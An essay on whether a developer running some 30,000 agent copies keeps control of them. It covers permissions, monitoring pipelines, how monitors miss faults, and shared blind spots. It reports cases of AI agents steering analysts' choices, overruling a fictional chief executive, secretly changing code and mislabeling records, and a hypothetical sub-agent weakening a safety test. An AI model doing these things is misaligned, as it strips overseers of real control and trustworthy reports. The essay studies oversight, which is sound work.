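| Send summaries of internal risk assessments (SB 53) | The large developer that trained the model | On paper, because officials don't receive the underlying data |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it (SB 53) | Any developer that trained a frontier model | Yes, if it never discovers the incident |
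| Follow its own framework (SB 53) | The large developer that trained the model | It depends on what the framework promises |
| Reassess a model after a material change (EU Code of Practice) | The provider, if it has signed the Code | No, but the provider judges which changes are material |
| Pay damages | Whoever a court holds responsible, usually the company that ran the agents | Yes, if it has the money |

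SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that watches its agents closely will have more to report than one that sees very little. The law also excuses a false statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that overlooked an incident might still have broken the law by not following its framework, though companies write these frameworks themselves.

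The California Legislature listed loss of control of a model separately from unauthorized access to its weights, but each counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury.

### Someone to answer and someone to order

Ownership still matters because it settles who is responsible for the copies. If a stolen model attacked a hospital from servers rented under a false name, officials might spend weeks looking for anyone to sue or arrest. If a developer's own agents did it, officials would already know where to find the company. A judge could order it to stop, prosecutors could question its managers, and the hospital could claim compensation. A company that knows this has a reason to spend money on oversight.

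Berle and Means wrote that ownership used to include responsibility. The owner of a horse has to feed it and bury it when it dies, but the owner of a share has no such duties. By this standard, a developer that owns copies of an AI is much closer to the owner of a horse than the developer's shareholders are.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much the company could lose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic's expected value as $1.5 trillion, so the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is less than a millionth of that. A lawsuit could cost far more, but a company can't pay for more damage than its assets cover, and money does little to remedy permanent harm.

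An order also works only if the company is able to carry it out. Suppose the agents have again rewritten some of the safety tests and made mistakes, and a regulator orders the company to restore every test they have changed since March. If the staff have a good record of the changes, they might finish in a week. If the changes are tangled up with thousands of others that later work relies on, the company may be unable to comply, however willing it is and however clear its ownership of the copies. A fine wouldn't change that, and American judges generally don't hold people in civil contempt for failing to do what they currently can't do.

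The state would still be better off than if the agents had no owner. It could make the company pay for the damage, seek a court order against releasing the next model, or send in outside experts. If stopping everything would help, it could turn to whoever supplies the chips or the electricity. But someone would still have to work out what the agents had changed in order to restore the tests.

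## What a developer authorizes when it runs many copies

Formal authorization is permission for a copy to run or act, given by a rule or by someone entitled to give it. The developer with 30,000 agents has to give most permissions by rule, long before anyone knows what the agents will use them for. If officials asked who had allowed the agents to change the company's safety tests, the company could probably find a permission on file.

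### Permission for a model, a copy, an action and a goal

People use the word "authorized" for several different permissions. Senior staff approve a model for employees to use, usually after testing it. An employee gives a copy permission to run by starting it. Permission can also cover a single action, such as deleting a file or merging a change into the company's code, or the goal the agent is supposed to achieve.

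Giving one of these permissions doesn't imply giving the others. The user who asked OpenAI's agent for the cheapest option had approved the goal of finding a good price, but not the purchase the agent went on to make. Conversely, an engineer who approves forty commands in a row may have looked at each one and still not know what they do together.

In practice, people seem to set the goals and delegate most of the actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction, so the people best able to judge each step probably approved the most steps at once.

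Companies also use AI classifiers to screen their agents' actions and block risky ones. But as Pistillo and colleagues point out, a classifier stops only what somebody has defined as risky, and users can change the categories and make exceptions. An agent may therefore be allowed to do something only because no rule forbids it.

### One standing permission

Suppose that in March the developer's head of research approves a rule that lets agents on the main platform start sub-agents, use a certain amount of computing power, and merge any change that passes the automatic checks. In June, an engineer asks an agent to cut the cost of testing new models by a fifth. The agent starts five sub-agents, one for each group of tests, and each of those starts five more, so 31 agents are now working on the engineer's request.

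One of the last 25 sub-agents is working on a test that asks a new model for help with something dangerous. The test makes the request ten times, because a model that usually refuses may occasionally agree. The sub-agent cuts this to two, which saves 80% of the cost. The change passes the automatic checks because the test still runs and produces a score. But if a new model would agree one time in ten, the change reduces the chance of catching it at least once from 65% to 19%.

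| Step | What permits it | What a person has considered |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the model for research | Senior staff's approval of the model | Its test results and the kind of work it will do |
| Agents may start sub-agents and merge changes | The March rule | Types of action, but no particular action |
| The first agent starts work on cheaper testing | The engineer's request | The goal |
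| It divides the tests among five sub-agents, which start 25 more | The March rule | Nothing about how they divide the work |
| One of the 25 cuts the repeats from ten to two | The March rule and the automatic checks | Nothing about this test |

No human considered the matter after the engineer made the request. The engineer had thought about cost, and the head of research had thought about types of action, but no person had asked whether this test could use fewer repeats. The company could still truthfully say that the change was authorized.

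Rules have always allowed things that their authors didn't foresee. A hospital may let nurses give certain painkillers without asking a doctor, relying on the nurse to consider the patient. The sub-agent might also have considered the change with some care. But the company would trust that judgment mainly because it had approved the model, and developers often test a model one copy at a time. The newsletter theslowai describes a study by Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators that compared single agents with teams in twelve simulated scenarios, mostly set in a consultancy. Each agent had passed Anthropic's alignment tests alone. The teams did better than single agents at the business goal but worse on ethics. Approving a model based on how one copy behaves may therefore not be a good reason to trust 31 copies working together.

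### Formal and real authority

Economists already have terms for this gap between permission and decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its model shows how a superior can lose most real authority while keeping full formal authority.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out at most one of several projects, which all look alike at first. Each would bring the superior some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as easier work or a better career. At least one project would be so bad for each of them that neither would want to choose without knowing more about the projects.

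Both then try to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favorite, and she approves it because it is likely to be better than doing nothing. If both fail, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore effectively makes the decision with probability (1 − E)e.

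The superior loses less by this when their interests are more similar. If her favorite project would earn her a profit of B, his favorite would earn her αB on average, where α is above zero and at most one. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect a profit of EB + (1 − E)eαB. The table below assumes e is 0.9 and B is 100.

| Chance that the superior is informed (E) | Superior decides | Subordinate decides | Nothing happens | Expected profit if α = 0.8 | Expected profit if α = 0.2 |
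|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 86 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 75 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 1% | about 89% | about 10% | 72 | 19 |

Her formal authority is the same in every row. Even in the last one, she has the right to overrule every proposal, but she hardly ever knows enough to have a reason to. The subordinate has chosen about 99% of the projects that go ahead in that row. Without anyone breaking a rule, this costs her relatively little profit if their interests are close, but more than two thirds of it if they aren't.

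The model also explains why a sensible superior may check less over time. She gets B if she investigates successfully, but she can expect eαB from approving whatever her subordinate proposes, so her gain from knowing is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8 and B at 100, that gain is 60 when he finds a good project half the time, and it falls to 28 if he improves to 90%. A developer whose agents keep getting better would likewise have less and less reason to check their work, and it could lose most of its real authority without deciding to give it up.

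But approving blindly makes sense only if it is better on average than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mostly assume it is, and note that a superior who might face a harmful proposal would first want information that rules it out. Suppose 999 of an agent's proposals each gain the company $1,000, while the thousandth costs it $2 million. The average proposal then loses about $1,000, so the company would do better to approve nothing it hasn't checked, even though a long run of good results would make blind approval look profitable.

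### Why superiors become overloaded

The more subordinates a manager has, the less she can know about what each one proposes. Suppose she has enough time to be informed about half of what 20 people propose. If her company gives her 1,000 people and no extra time, she can be informed about only 1% of what they propose. Each subordinate's share of the decisions then rises from 45% to 89%, as in the first and last rows of the table. Critics of the conglomerates of the 1960s said that headquarters was responsible for too many businesses to understand or influence what they did.

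In the model, the most profitable company always overloads its superiors. It hires an extra employee even though doing so would reduce profit if everyone else behaved as before. The extra hire is worthwhile because a busier superior interferes less, and people who expect less interference try harder to find good projects. A superior couldn't achieve this by promising not to interfere, since nobody would believe she would keep the promise when she had a reason to intervene.

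This argument for overload probably doesn't apply to AI agents. It depends on people losing motivation when a boss overrules them, whereas an agent will presumably search just as hard whether or not anybody checks the result. If so, the company gains no extra effort by checking less, and it should stop adding agents once another one is worth less than the human attention it needs.

A developer could easily go past that point because its budget includes the chips but not the attention of its staff. Aghion and Tirole make a similar argument about companies in general, and suggest that in-house projects should have to promise a higher return because they take up headquarters' time. At Anthropic, agents spend most of their session time waiting for a person to reply, which suggests that human attention is already scarce there.

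In the model, urgency weakens oversight further. If a product will soon be out of date, every week of investigation is a week of lost sales, so the superior checks only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. AI developers often work under this kind of pressure, because a new AI system may lead its rivals for only a few months.

Many companies deal with the shortage of attention by letting people act first and checking their decisions afterward. In the model, the superior then reverses a decision only if the harm outweighs the trouble of reversing it. Reversal can get harder with time. On the day the sub-agent cut the repeats, the developer could have restored them in minutes. Once three new AI models have passed the weaker test, the developer would have to retest all three and perhaps withdraw one that its staff now depend on.

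### Delegating the work, the checking and the decisions

The same concern arises for a whole AI company when it delegates the work, the checking and the decisions to agents, which Apollo calls "handoff". Pistillo and colleagues assess how far each of these three kinds of delegation has gone.

Anthropic has delegated much of its AI research and development to AI agents. It estimates that more than 90% of this work is at level three or above on a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy). At level three, agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging in November 2026.

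People are also doing less of the review, and look at less than 0.01% of what the agents do. Agents even help produce the evidence people use to make decisions, by generating test data and summarizing evaluation results.

Decision-making has shifted least from people to AI. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into setting direction, which means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorizing steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse. Senior staff and safety committees still authorize those steps. People also set the broad direction, but in one Anthropic project that was their only meaningful contribution, since the agents designed every experiment.

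Independent evidence also suggests that people still choose the large aims. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark of research judgment, cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. The benchmark asks models to propose five cheap experiments that would test an idea early. About three in five of the proposals from the four larger models were good, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. The models were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them, which is a reason for a company not to let them choose its research yet.

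Pistillo and colleagues want companies to tell the government which decisions they will never delegate. Their examples include approving an expensive training run, releasing a model or deploying it internally, weakening the oversight of agents, and pausing development on safety grounds. It is unclear what companies would list now. Anthropic has said it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions," but has not said which ones.

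A list would at least let outsiders notice when a company removes something from it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies also track their agents' permissions and their own use of AI in high-stakes decisions. A record of permissions would have been more useful in the case of the cheaper test, because it would have shown that any agent working on costs could also change the safety tests.

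The list alone might not have helped, because it protects a decision only if somebody recognizes it as reserved. Cutting the repeats looked like a way to save money, but it weakened the company's oversight of its next model. When the safety committee later approves that model for release, people will be making a listed decision, but they will base it on a score that a sub-agent made less reliable, and they may never hear about the change.

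Pistillo and colleagues therefore also ask companies to report how they make sure people form their own judgment, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. The second request is needed only if an agent might ignore the limits on its authority. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that in one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude overruled a fictional version of the company's own chief executive. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, thought Claude might have had ethical motives but called the case "clearly an example of AI out of control." In 1951, the economist Herbert Simon defined authority as covering only the orders that a worker is willing to accept. For an AI agent, that range depends on its training, and the company may not know exactly where it ends.

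### The analysts who followed their agents

Pistillo and colleagues argue that human approval may not mean a human decision. They cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favor. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic ran the trial. The company published it on October 27, 2026, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

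The fullest account is Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in working out causes from data. Of these, 50 used Claude Code and 11 chose to work without an agent. The analysts had to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice program for its members. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

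For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would argue for, and didn't tell the analyst. The agent was not allowed to misrepresent the data, and it had to change its position if the evidence went against it. Without any influence, the analysts would have matched the agent's option about half the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports match rates for each choice, from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity.

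The 86% includes analysts who would have picked the same option anyway, so the agents settled a smaller share of the choices. For example, if the agents settled 72% of the choices and the other 28% split evenly, the result would be 86%. The clearest evidence of influence comes from analysts who had already stated a preference. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

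Most participants didn't seem to notice how much they had relied on the agent. When explaining their choices, 77% used the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52% felt that the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agents had influenced this group about as much as they had influenced those who credited the agent.

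The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent's position favored expanding the program, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it didn't. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the researchers' main model (p = 0.069). By that stage, the analysts had calculated results and a target to compare them with, so an argument had less influence, but the methods the agents had argued for helped produce those results.

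TecnoAndroid also objects that both options were always defensible, and that accepting a good argument doesn't mean giving up your own judgment. The objection is fair against the more alarming headlines. An analyst who has no strong view about how to weight the farms loses little by following the agent, just as a superior loses little when α is close to one. The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than usual in order to measure them, and they tested only one task and one model. The agents may even have helped. Analysts who used one finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90, and 3 of the 50 made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked alone. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the agents may not explain the difference.

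Still, a series of defensible choices can determine the answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs and had them analyze the same data on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions. They tried different analyses, then tended to pick final versions that fitted the beliefs they had been given. A developer measuring how dangerous its next model is would face similar choices, such as how often to repeat a question or which refusals to count.

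The analysts were also better placed than the superior in the economists' model, because they had the data, training and time to find out for themselves. Even so, the agents had most of the real authority over their own methods. A safety committee member with ten minutes for each proposal would probably do no better.

### Approval by people who were misled or did not understand

A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about it hasn't really authorized it. But a customer who signs a contract without reading it is usually still bound. We treat the two differently partly because the customer could have read the contract, and partly because the seller has a right to rely on the signature.

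An AI agent doesn't need this kind of protection, so the developer has no reason to let a change stand merely because a tired engineer approved it. But people outside the company do need protection, and a hospital harmed by the developer's model shouldn't lose its claim because the managers didn't understand what they had signed. So permission given without understanding can make a company responsible for what its agents do, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether anyone there was in control.

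Lawyers disagree about how far responsibility should depend on real authority. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view that courts should hold directors and parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they could then have known more about each one. That may be fair to the head of a large conglomerate, but applied to AI, it would give a developer an excuse for running more agents than its staff could follow.

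Deception is a clearer case. In simulated high-stakes work, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed AI agents secretly changing code and mislabeling records to influence what happened next. A manager who signs off on such work has approved only the version the agent presented. As with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a sanctioned copy acted without authorization.

The trial with the analysts falls somewhere in between. The agents said nothing false, but the analysts mistook their advocacy for advice. We don't object to one-sided arguments from a lawyer, because everyone in the courtroom knows whose side the lawyer is on. Outside an experiment, an agent might acquire a preference in training without anyone noticing. Nobody would then be deceiving the person who gives approval, but that person would be no better informed. The Insider quotes the researchers' warning that AI preferences nobody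 chose could influence policy and research in this way.

Chan and colleagues say that people oversee AI research only to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. A manager can meet this standard without understanding everything that 30,000 agents do, just as a patient can give valid consent without knowing how to operate, as long as someone explains the main risks and alternatives. The safety committee would need to know only that the cheaper test now includes the dangerous question twice instead of ten times. It is hard to pick out that change from all the others the agents made.

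### Whether trust in staff carries over to agents

Many managers would say that none of this is new. Organizations have always relied on trust, and the people at the top approve much that they haven't examined. Aghion and Tirole give the example of executives who approve their divisions' projects without question, while a board that the executives dominate does little to control them. If authorization required full understanding, large companies could have authorized very little.

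Routine approval doesn't prove a loss of control, as the managers say. A good superior may leave small matters to her staff and step in only when something important comes up. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows enough to intervene and chooses not to. A developer could claim the same only if it knew which of its agents' decisions were important, and nobody at this developer knew that the number of repeats was important.

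Companies also trust employees because they hire carefully and because employees have a lot to lose, which an agent doesn't. But a developer can test a model on thousands of trial tasks before giving it a job and keep a complete record of its work, which no employer can do with a person. Chan and colleagues suggest that such records could make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's. A developer that used these advantages well might have better reason to trust its agents than most companies have to trust their staff.

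Copies of one model are less independent than employees, however. A company that hires 1,000 people decides whether to trust each of them separately, while a developer that runs 30,000 copies mostly makes that decision once. If one of the 1,000 employees wants to weaken a safety test, a colleague will probably object. Copies with the same weights may well share the same blind spot, including the copy that reviews the change. Mediafax reports that the researchers have a related concern that several teams could reach the same conclusion and take this as confirmation, when they had all used models with the same preference.

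Managers also use results to judge whether they have trusted the wrong person, but results can be hard to interpret. In an Anthropic experiment called Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for volunteers, who each had a budget of $100. According to The Decoder, people with weaker agents got worse deals and didn't notice, though they could have compared prices afterward. A similar comparison wouldn't reveal a dangerous behavior that a safety test missed, because the test result would be the same as a safe model's.

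A company could measure how effective its approval process is with a test that Pistillo and colleagues propose. Someone mixes deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counts how many the approvers reject. If the developer's safety committee rejected 2 out of 20, that would suggest that E is about 0.1, which would leave about 81% of the decisions to agents that have a proposal ready 90% of the time. The true value might be lower, because people tend to be more careful when they suspect a test. Even a committee that rejected all 20 could judge only the proposals that reached it, and the March rule did not require the change to the safety test to go to the committee.

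## Whether people can see what the copies are doing

The developer's safety committee never heard about the cheaper test, but the company could have learned of it from its own records. The leading developers keep a transcript of what each agent reads, writes and does, so nearly everything the 30,000 agents do is visible in principle. But a transcript is useful only if somebody reads it, and the first reader is nearly always another AI.

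### From an action to a human reader

Anthropic has published the fullest figures on this kind of monitoring. On its most-used internal platform, an online monitor checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out, usually within seconds, and can block them. According to Mint, the monitor covers every action on that platform. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

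A second, offline monitor reviews the transcripts afterward for problems that develop gradually or involve several agents, which a check on one action at a time could miss. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize these, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to a person. Pistillo and colleagues say the person almost always reads a case within a week of the session, or within a few days when a model is new.

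Only one flag in 2,000 therefore reaches a human reader. By then, software has already decided which cases matter most.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three things Anthropic measures about its monitoring: coverage (how much of the activity the monitors check), latency (how quickly they check it) and escalation rate (how much they pass on for a closer look). None of these shows how many problems the monitors miss. We would expect a very low block rate if individual agents rarely misbehave, as Anthropic says, but also if the monitor overlooked most misbehavior.

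Suppose the hypothetical developer uses the same system. When the sub-agent cuts the repeats in the safety test from ten to two, the online monitor detects only a permitted file edit, and the offline monitor receives a transcript of an agent saving money as instructed. A good monitor might still flag the change, but only if it linked the number of repeats to the chance of catching a rare dangerous answer. Otherwise, no safety reviewer would open the transcript, as with the great majority of transcripts.

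### The share that people read

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues calculated it. The offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, which Anthropic says is one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week. If people read 50 of those, they read between 0.00005% and 0.0001%, or one in every one to two million. Apollo's headline figure of "less than 0.01%" is deliberately cautious.

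The estimate assumes that the weekly count and the flag rate describe the same activity, and it covers only one platform. It also counts every transcript equally, although some must be much longer than others. With 30,000 agents running at a time, 50 to 100 million transcripts a week would mean that each agent starts a new one every three to six minutes, so most transcripts are probably short. If the 50 that people read are long ones, the share of the activity people see is larger than the estimated percentage, but still tiny.

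Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 reporting that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review. That is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, or 10 to 200 times Anthropic's share. The two companies may not count sessions in the same way, and sending a case for review doesn't necessarily mean that somebody reads it, so these figures don't establish that OpenAI watches its agents more closely.

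Both figures also leave out the reading that employees do as part of their work. An engineer who asks an agent for code will usually look at some of it. But Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which NDTV says drew on internal data and 17 interviews, found that staff couldn't read everything their agents produced. Inc. Russia reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working time to do so. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, just over half a working day per week.

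The two accounts differ by a factor of about five, and the smaller amount of reading would be manageable. But both describe the non-technical staff, and engineers who run hundreds of agents would have far more to read. People also learn less from reading an agent's output than from reading how the agent produced it. The engineer who wanted cheaper testing could read a correct report that costs had fallen by a fifth without learning which tests had become weaker.

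### What 50 transcripts can reveal

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains something the company would want to stop. If staff read 50 random transcripts a week, they would find a bad one in only about 5% of weeks, because the chance that all 50 are fine is 0.999^50, or about 95%. With 50 million transcripts a week, about 50,000 would be bad.

If the readers keep going for a year, they will have read 2,600 transcripts, and the chance that they have seen at least one bad one rises to 93%. The size of the workforce hardly matters, for the same reason that a pollster doesn't need a much bigger sample in a bigger country. Reading transcripts at random is therefore a reasonable way to learn how often agents do something fairly common.

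Checking a random sample of transcripts is almost useless for finding something rare. If one agent tampered with the training of the next model in a single session, a random sample of 50 transcripts out of 50 million would have a one in a million chance of including that session. A clean sample is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Even if one transcript in 20 were bad, a random sample of 50 would contain no bad ones about 8% of the time.

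A monitor improves people's odds of finding a bad transcript by flagging transcripts for them to read. The table below assumes 50 million transcripts, of which 50,000 are bad, and a monitor that flags 100,000. People then read 50 of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random.

| Share of the bad transcripts that the monitor flags | Bad transcripts among the 100,000 flags | Chance that people read at least one |
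|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40,000 | Practically certain |
| 5% | 2,500 | 72% |
| 1% | 500 | 22% |
| 0.2% (no better than chance) | 100 | 5% |
| 0.02% | 10 | 0.5% |

Even a poor monitor that flags only 5% of the bad transcripts raises the chance that people see the fault from 5% to 72%. Anthropic's system should do better still, since it picks the cases that look most serious instead of drawing them at random. But the last row is also possible. If the monitor has the same blind spot as the agents, it may rate their faulty work better than average, and people would then be less likely to see the fault than if they had picked transcripts at random.

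The same monitor can be in the first row for one kind of problem and the last row for another. Staff who read only flagged cases would have trouble noticing this, because they would see many problems the monitor caught and some false alarms, but none of the problems it missed. To find those, somebody has to read transcripts the monitor didn't flag.

Human reviewers can also handle only a limited number of flags. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000, which would take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week, though they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. The example also assumes that a person must review all 5,000 cases, whereas Anthropic's filters already reduce 100,000 flags to 50 in an ordinary week. The greater danger may be that the filters still pass only 50 flags during the incident, so reviewers don't realize how many similar cases there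 are.

### Why copies fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they calculate the same probabilities from the same input. Each copy picks the next word partly at random, so two copies may phrase an answer differently or try different solutions. But if training left the model with a mistaken idea about statistics, every copy starts with that idea, including any copy the company uses as a monitor.

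Employees learned their jobs in different places and from different people, so they tend to have different weaknesses. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in ten. Five reviewers who miss faults independently of each other will together miss only one fault in 100,000. Five copies with exactly the same blind spot will still miss one in ten, so the company gains nothing from the four extra reviews.

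Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. People in one company share training and deadlines, and some approve a document because a colleague already has. The seven people who took part in approving the Starbucks Korea promotion were clearly not seven independent checks. Copies with different instructions or information can also catch some of each other's mistakes. But if every copy misses the same 8% of faults, adding more copies cannot bring the miss rate below 8%.

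A monitor based on a different model should share fewer blind spots with the agents. It would probably still share some, because developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways. A company may also be reluctant to show its unreleased research to a competitor's model.

Similarity does make shared mistakes easier to find. If every copy makes the same mistake in ordinary work, it will recur often enough that reviewers will soon find it in a small random sample. A company with 1,000 human employees might instead have to discover each person's bad habits separately.

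The problem is faults that appear only in unusual circumstances. All the copies may behave well for months, then meet a new kind of task and go wrong in the same way at the same time. Employees rarely do this unless they have planned it. A long good record from 30,000 copies is therefore much weaker evidence than the same record from 30,000 people, because the copies are closer to one worker observed in 30,000 places.

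### The case that this is still control

Reading one transcript in a million looks like neglect, and many scholars in the 1980s made a similar complaint about the US Congress, which they thought was failing to oversee federal agencies. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that these critics had been looking for the wrong kind of oversight.

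McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In a fire alarm system, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. When Congress patrols, it spends much of its time on decisions that harmed nobody, and it still misses many harmful ones because it sees only a sample.

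A developer could likewise argue that nobody needs to read 50 million transcripts if an alarm reliably flags the ones that matter. If the 50 cases that reach people each week really are the worst ones, reading them may be a better use of staff time than reading 5,000 at random.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for confidence. They expect AI to transform the economy gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in charge. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as workers in the industrial revolution went from doing physical labor to operating machines. They think people can keep control without approving every action, by using audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access. Companies have a commercial reason to use these methods,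 because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of Anthropic employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. According to Infobae, 20% of employees said in an internal survey in April that they had gone from doing tasks to "managing Claudes". Engineers described themselves as becoming "leaders and managers of agents", according to the company's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Employees also spend 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which the company attributes partly to checking decisions that one person used to make alone.

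This is good evidence that supervision is becoming a larger part of the job, but weaker evidence that supervision is keeping up with the agents' work. The 22% includes giving agents instructions as well as checking what they did, and the number of agent hours has also been growing. Inc. Russia quotes a Drexel University professor who worries about the people in this role. An AI system may work reliably for months, so its supervisor learns that checking rarely changes anything, but the company still expects that person to notice and step in when the system makes a serious mistake.

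### When the alarm is another AI

Fire alarms work for Congress largely because the people who raise them are outside the agency and have something to lose. A farmer who wrongly loses a subsidy knows it even if the agency's files look perfect, and has a strong reason to complain. An AI monitor loses nothing when an agent does harm, and it has to rely on the files. It is more like a police patrol that covers every street and reports what it sees. No police force has ever had such coverage, but the monitor may have been trained in the same way as the agents it watches.

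A developer also has some fire alarms in the original sense, since engineers complain when their programs stop working and customers complain when they get bad answers. These complaints help when the harm quickly reaches someone who can recognize it. They are much less likely to reveal a weakened safety test, because the test still runs, everyone is pleased with the savings, and nobody is hurt unless a dangerous model later gets through. The commercial pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor describe has the same limitation, since it gives a company good reason to fix mistakes that cost it money, while the weakened test saves money.

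Inside the company, alarms can also compete for a supervisor's attention. Infobae reports that an engineer at Anthropic told the researchers that supervising agents was like looking after several children who all raise their concerns with equal urgency. If agents raise trivial questions as urgently as serious warnings, the supervisor has to check both.

Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes one of Anthropic's newer systems, in which the same copy of Claude that answers a user assesses the conversation right afterward and notes any sign of harm for later review. The system covers much of Claude's customer traffic but, going by this account, not the company's internal agents. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive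 rate of 1%.

Those are useful results for such an inexpensive check. But if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a system with these rates would raise about 13 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught, which helps explain why companies put more AI filters between the flags and the human readers. The 78% also comes from a comparison with another AI system, so harms that both systems miss would not lower it. In customer conversations, the company mainly suspects the user, so Claude is reporting on somebody else. If the company suspected the agent, the agent's own report would be much less useful.

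Monitoring may also be getting harder. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI models are getting better at hiding their misalignment, recognizing evaluations, and changing their behavior in response.

Another weakness is that it may be unclear who decides what should set off an alarm. Carlucci and colleagues built a model of a typical developer from public documents and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in how these describe control. The documents describe monitors, access controls and restricted environments in some detail, but not who writes the rules that these controls enforce. They also describe reviews of individual code changes, but no equivalent check on the combined effect of those changes. A company might exempt one noisy category from its alarms in March and another in May, each for a good reason, and by autumn nobody would know how much the monitors still cover. Carlucci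 and colleagues caution that companies may have people in charge of this without saying so publicly.

### Testing the whole chain

Apollo proposes testing a safety committee with planted flaws. Similar tests could help show whether monitors and their human reviewers can be trusted. American airport security tests its staff this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens they are watching. Medical laboratories have to analyze samples whose correct results the inspectors already know.

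Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo has tested automated monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into real agents' transcripts. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human review that follows. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarizing and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

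Many of the faults a monitor flags can be lost in later steps. Suppose a company plants 100 faults and its monitor flags 90. If the filters then pass 60 to human readers, who recognize 45, the company has missed 55 faults, though its monitor missed only 10. Apollo therefore wants companies to measure the whole chain from the agent's action to the human reader. Even that would cover only the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant. If the company asked its agents to invent the faults, the agents would probably suggest few that fall in their own blind spots.

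Random reading can help with faults that nobody thought of, and the developer could do much more of it. If each of its 1,000 employees spent half an hour a week reading one random transcript, this would take a little over 1% of their working time. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, they would have a 63% chance of reading at least one bad transcript each week, compared with 5% if only 50 transcripts were read. Most of the transcripts they read would be ones the monitor had not flagged, so they could also learn what it misses. But an employee who opened the transcript about the cheaper test would still need to know why the test had used the same question ten times.

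## Whether people can stop the copies

Stopping copies helps only if the harm is still happening or has yet to happen. Suppose the employee does know why the test repeated its question, and reports the problem that afternoon. There may be nothing left to stop, because the sub-agent that cut the repeats finished its job weeks ago. The company can then only restore the test and recheck the models that passed the shortened version.

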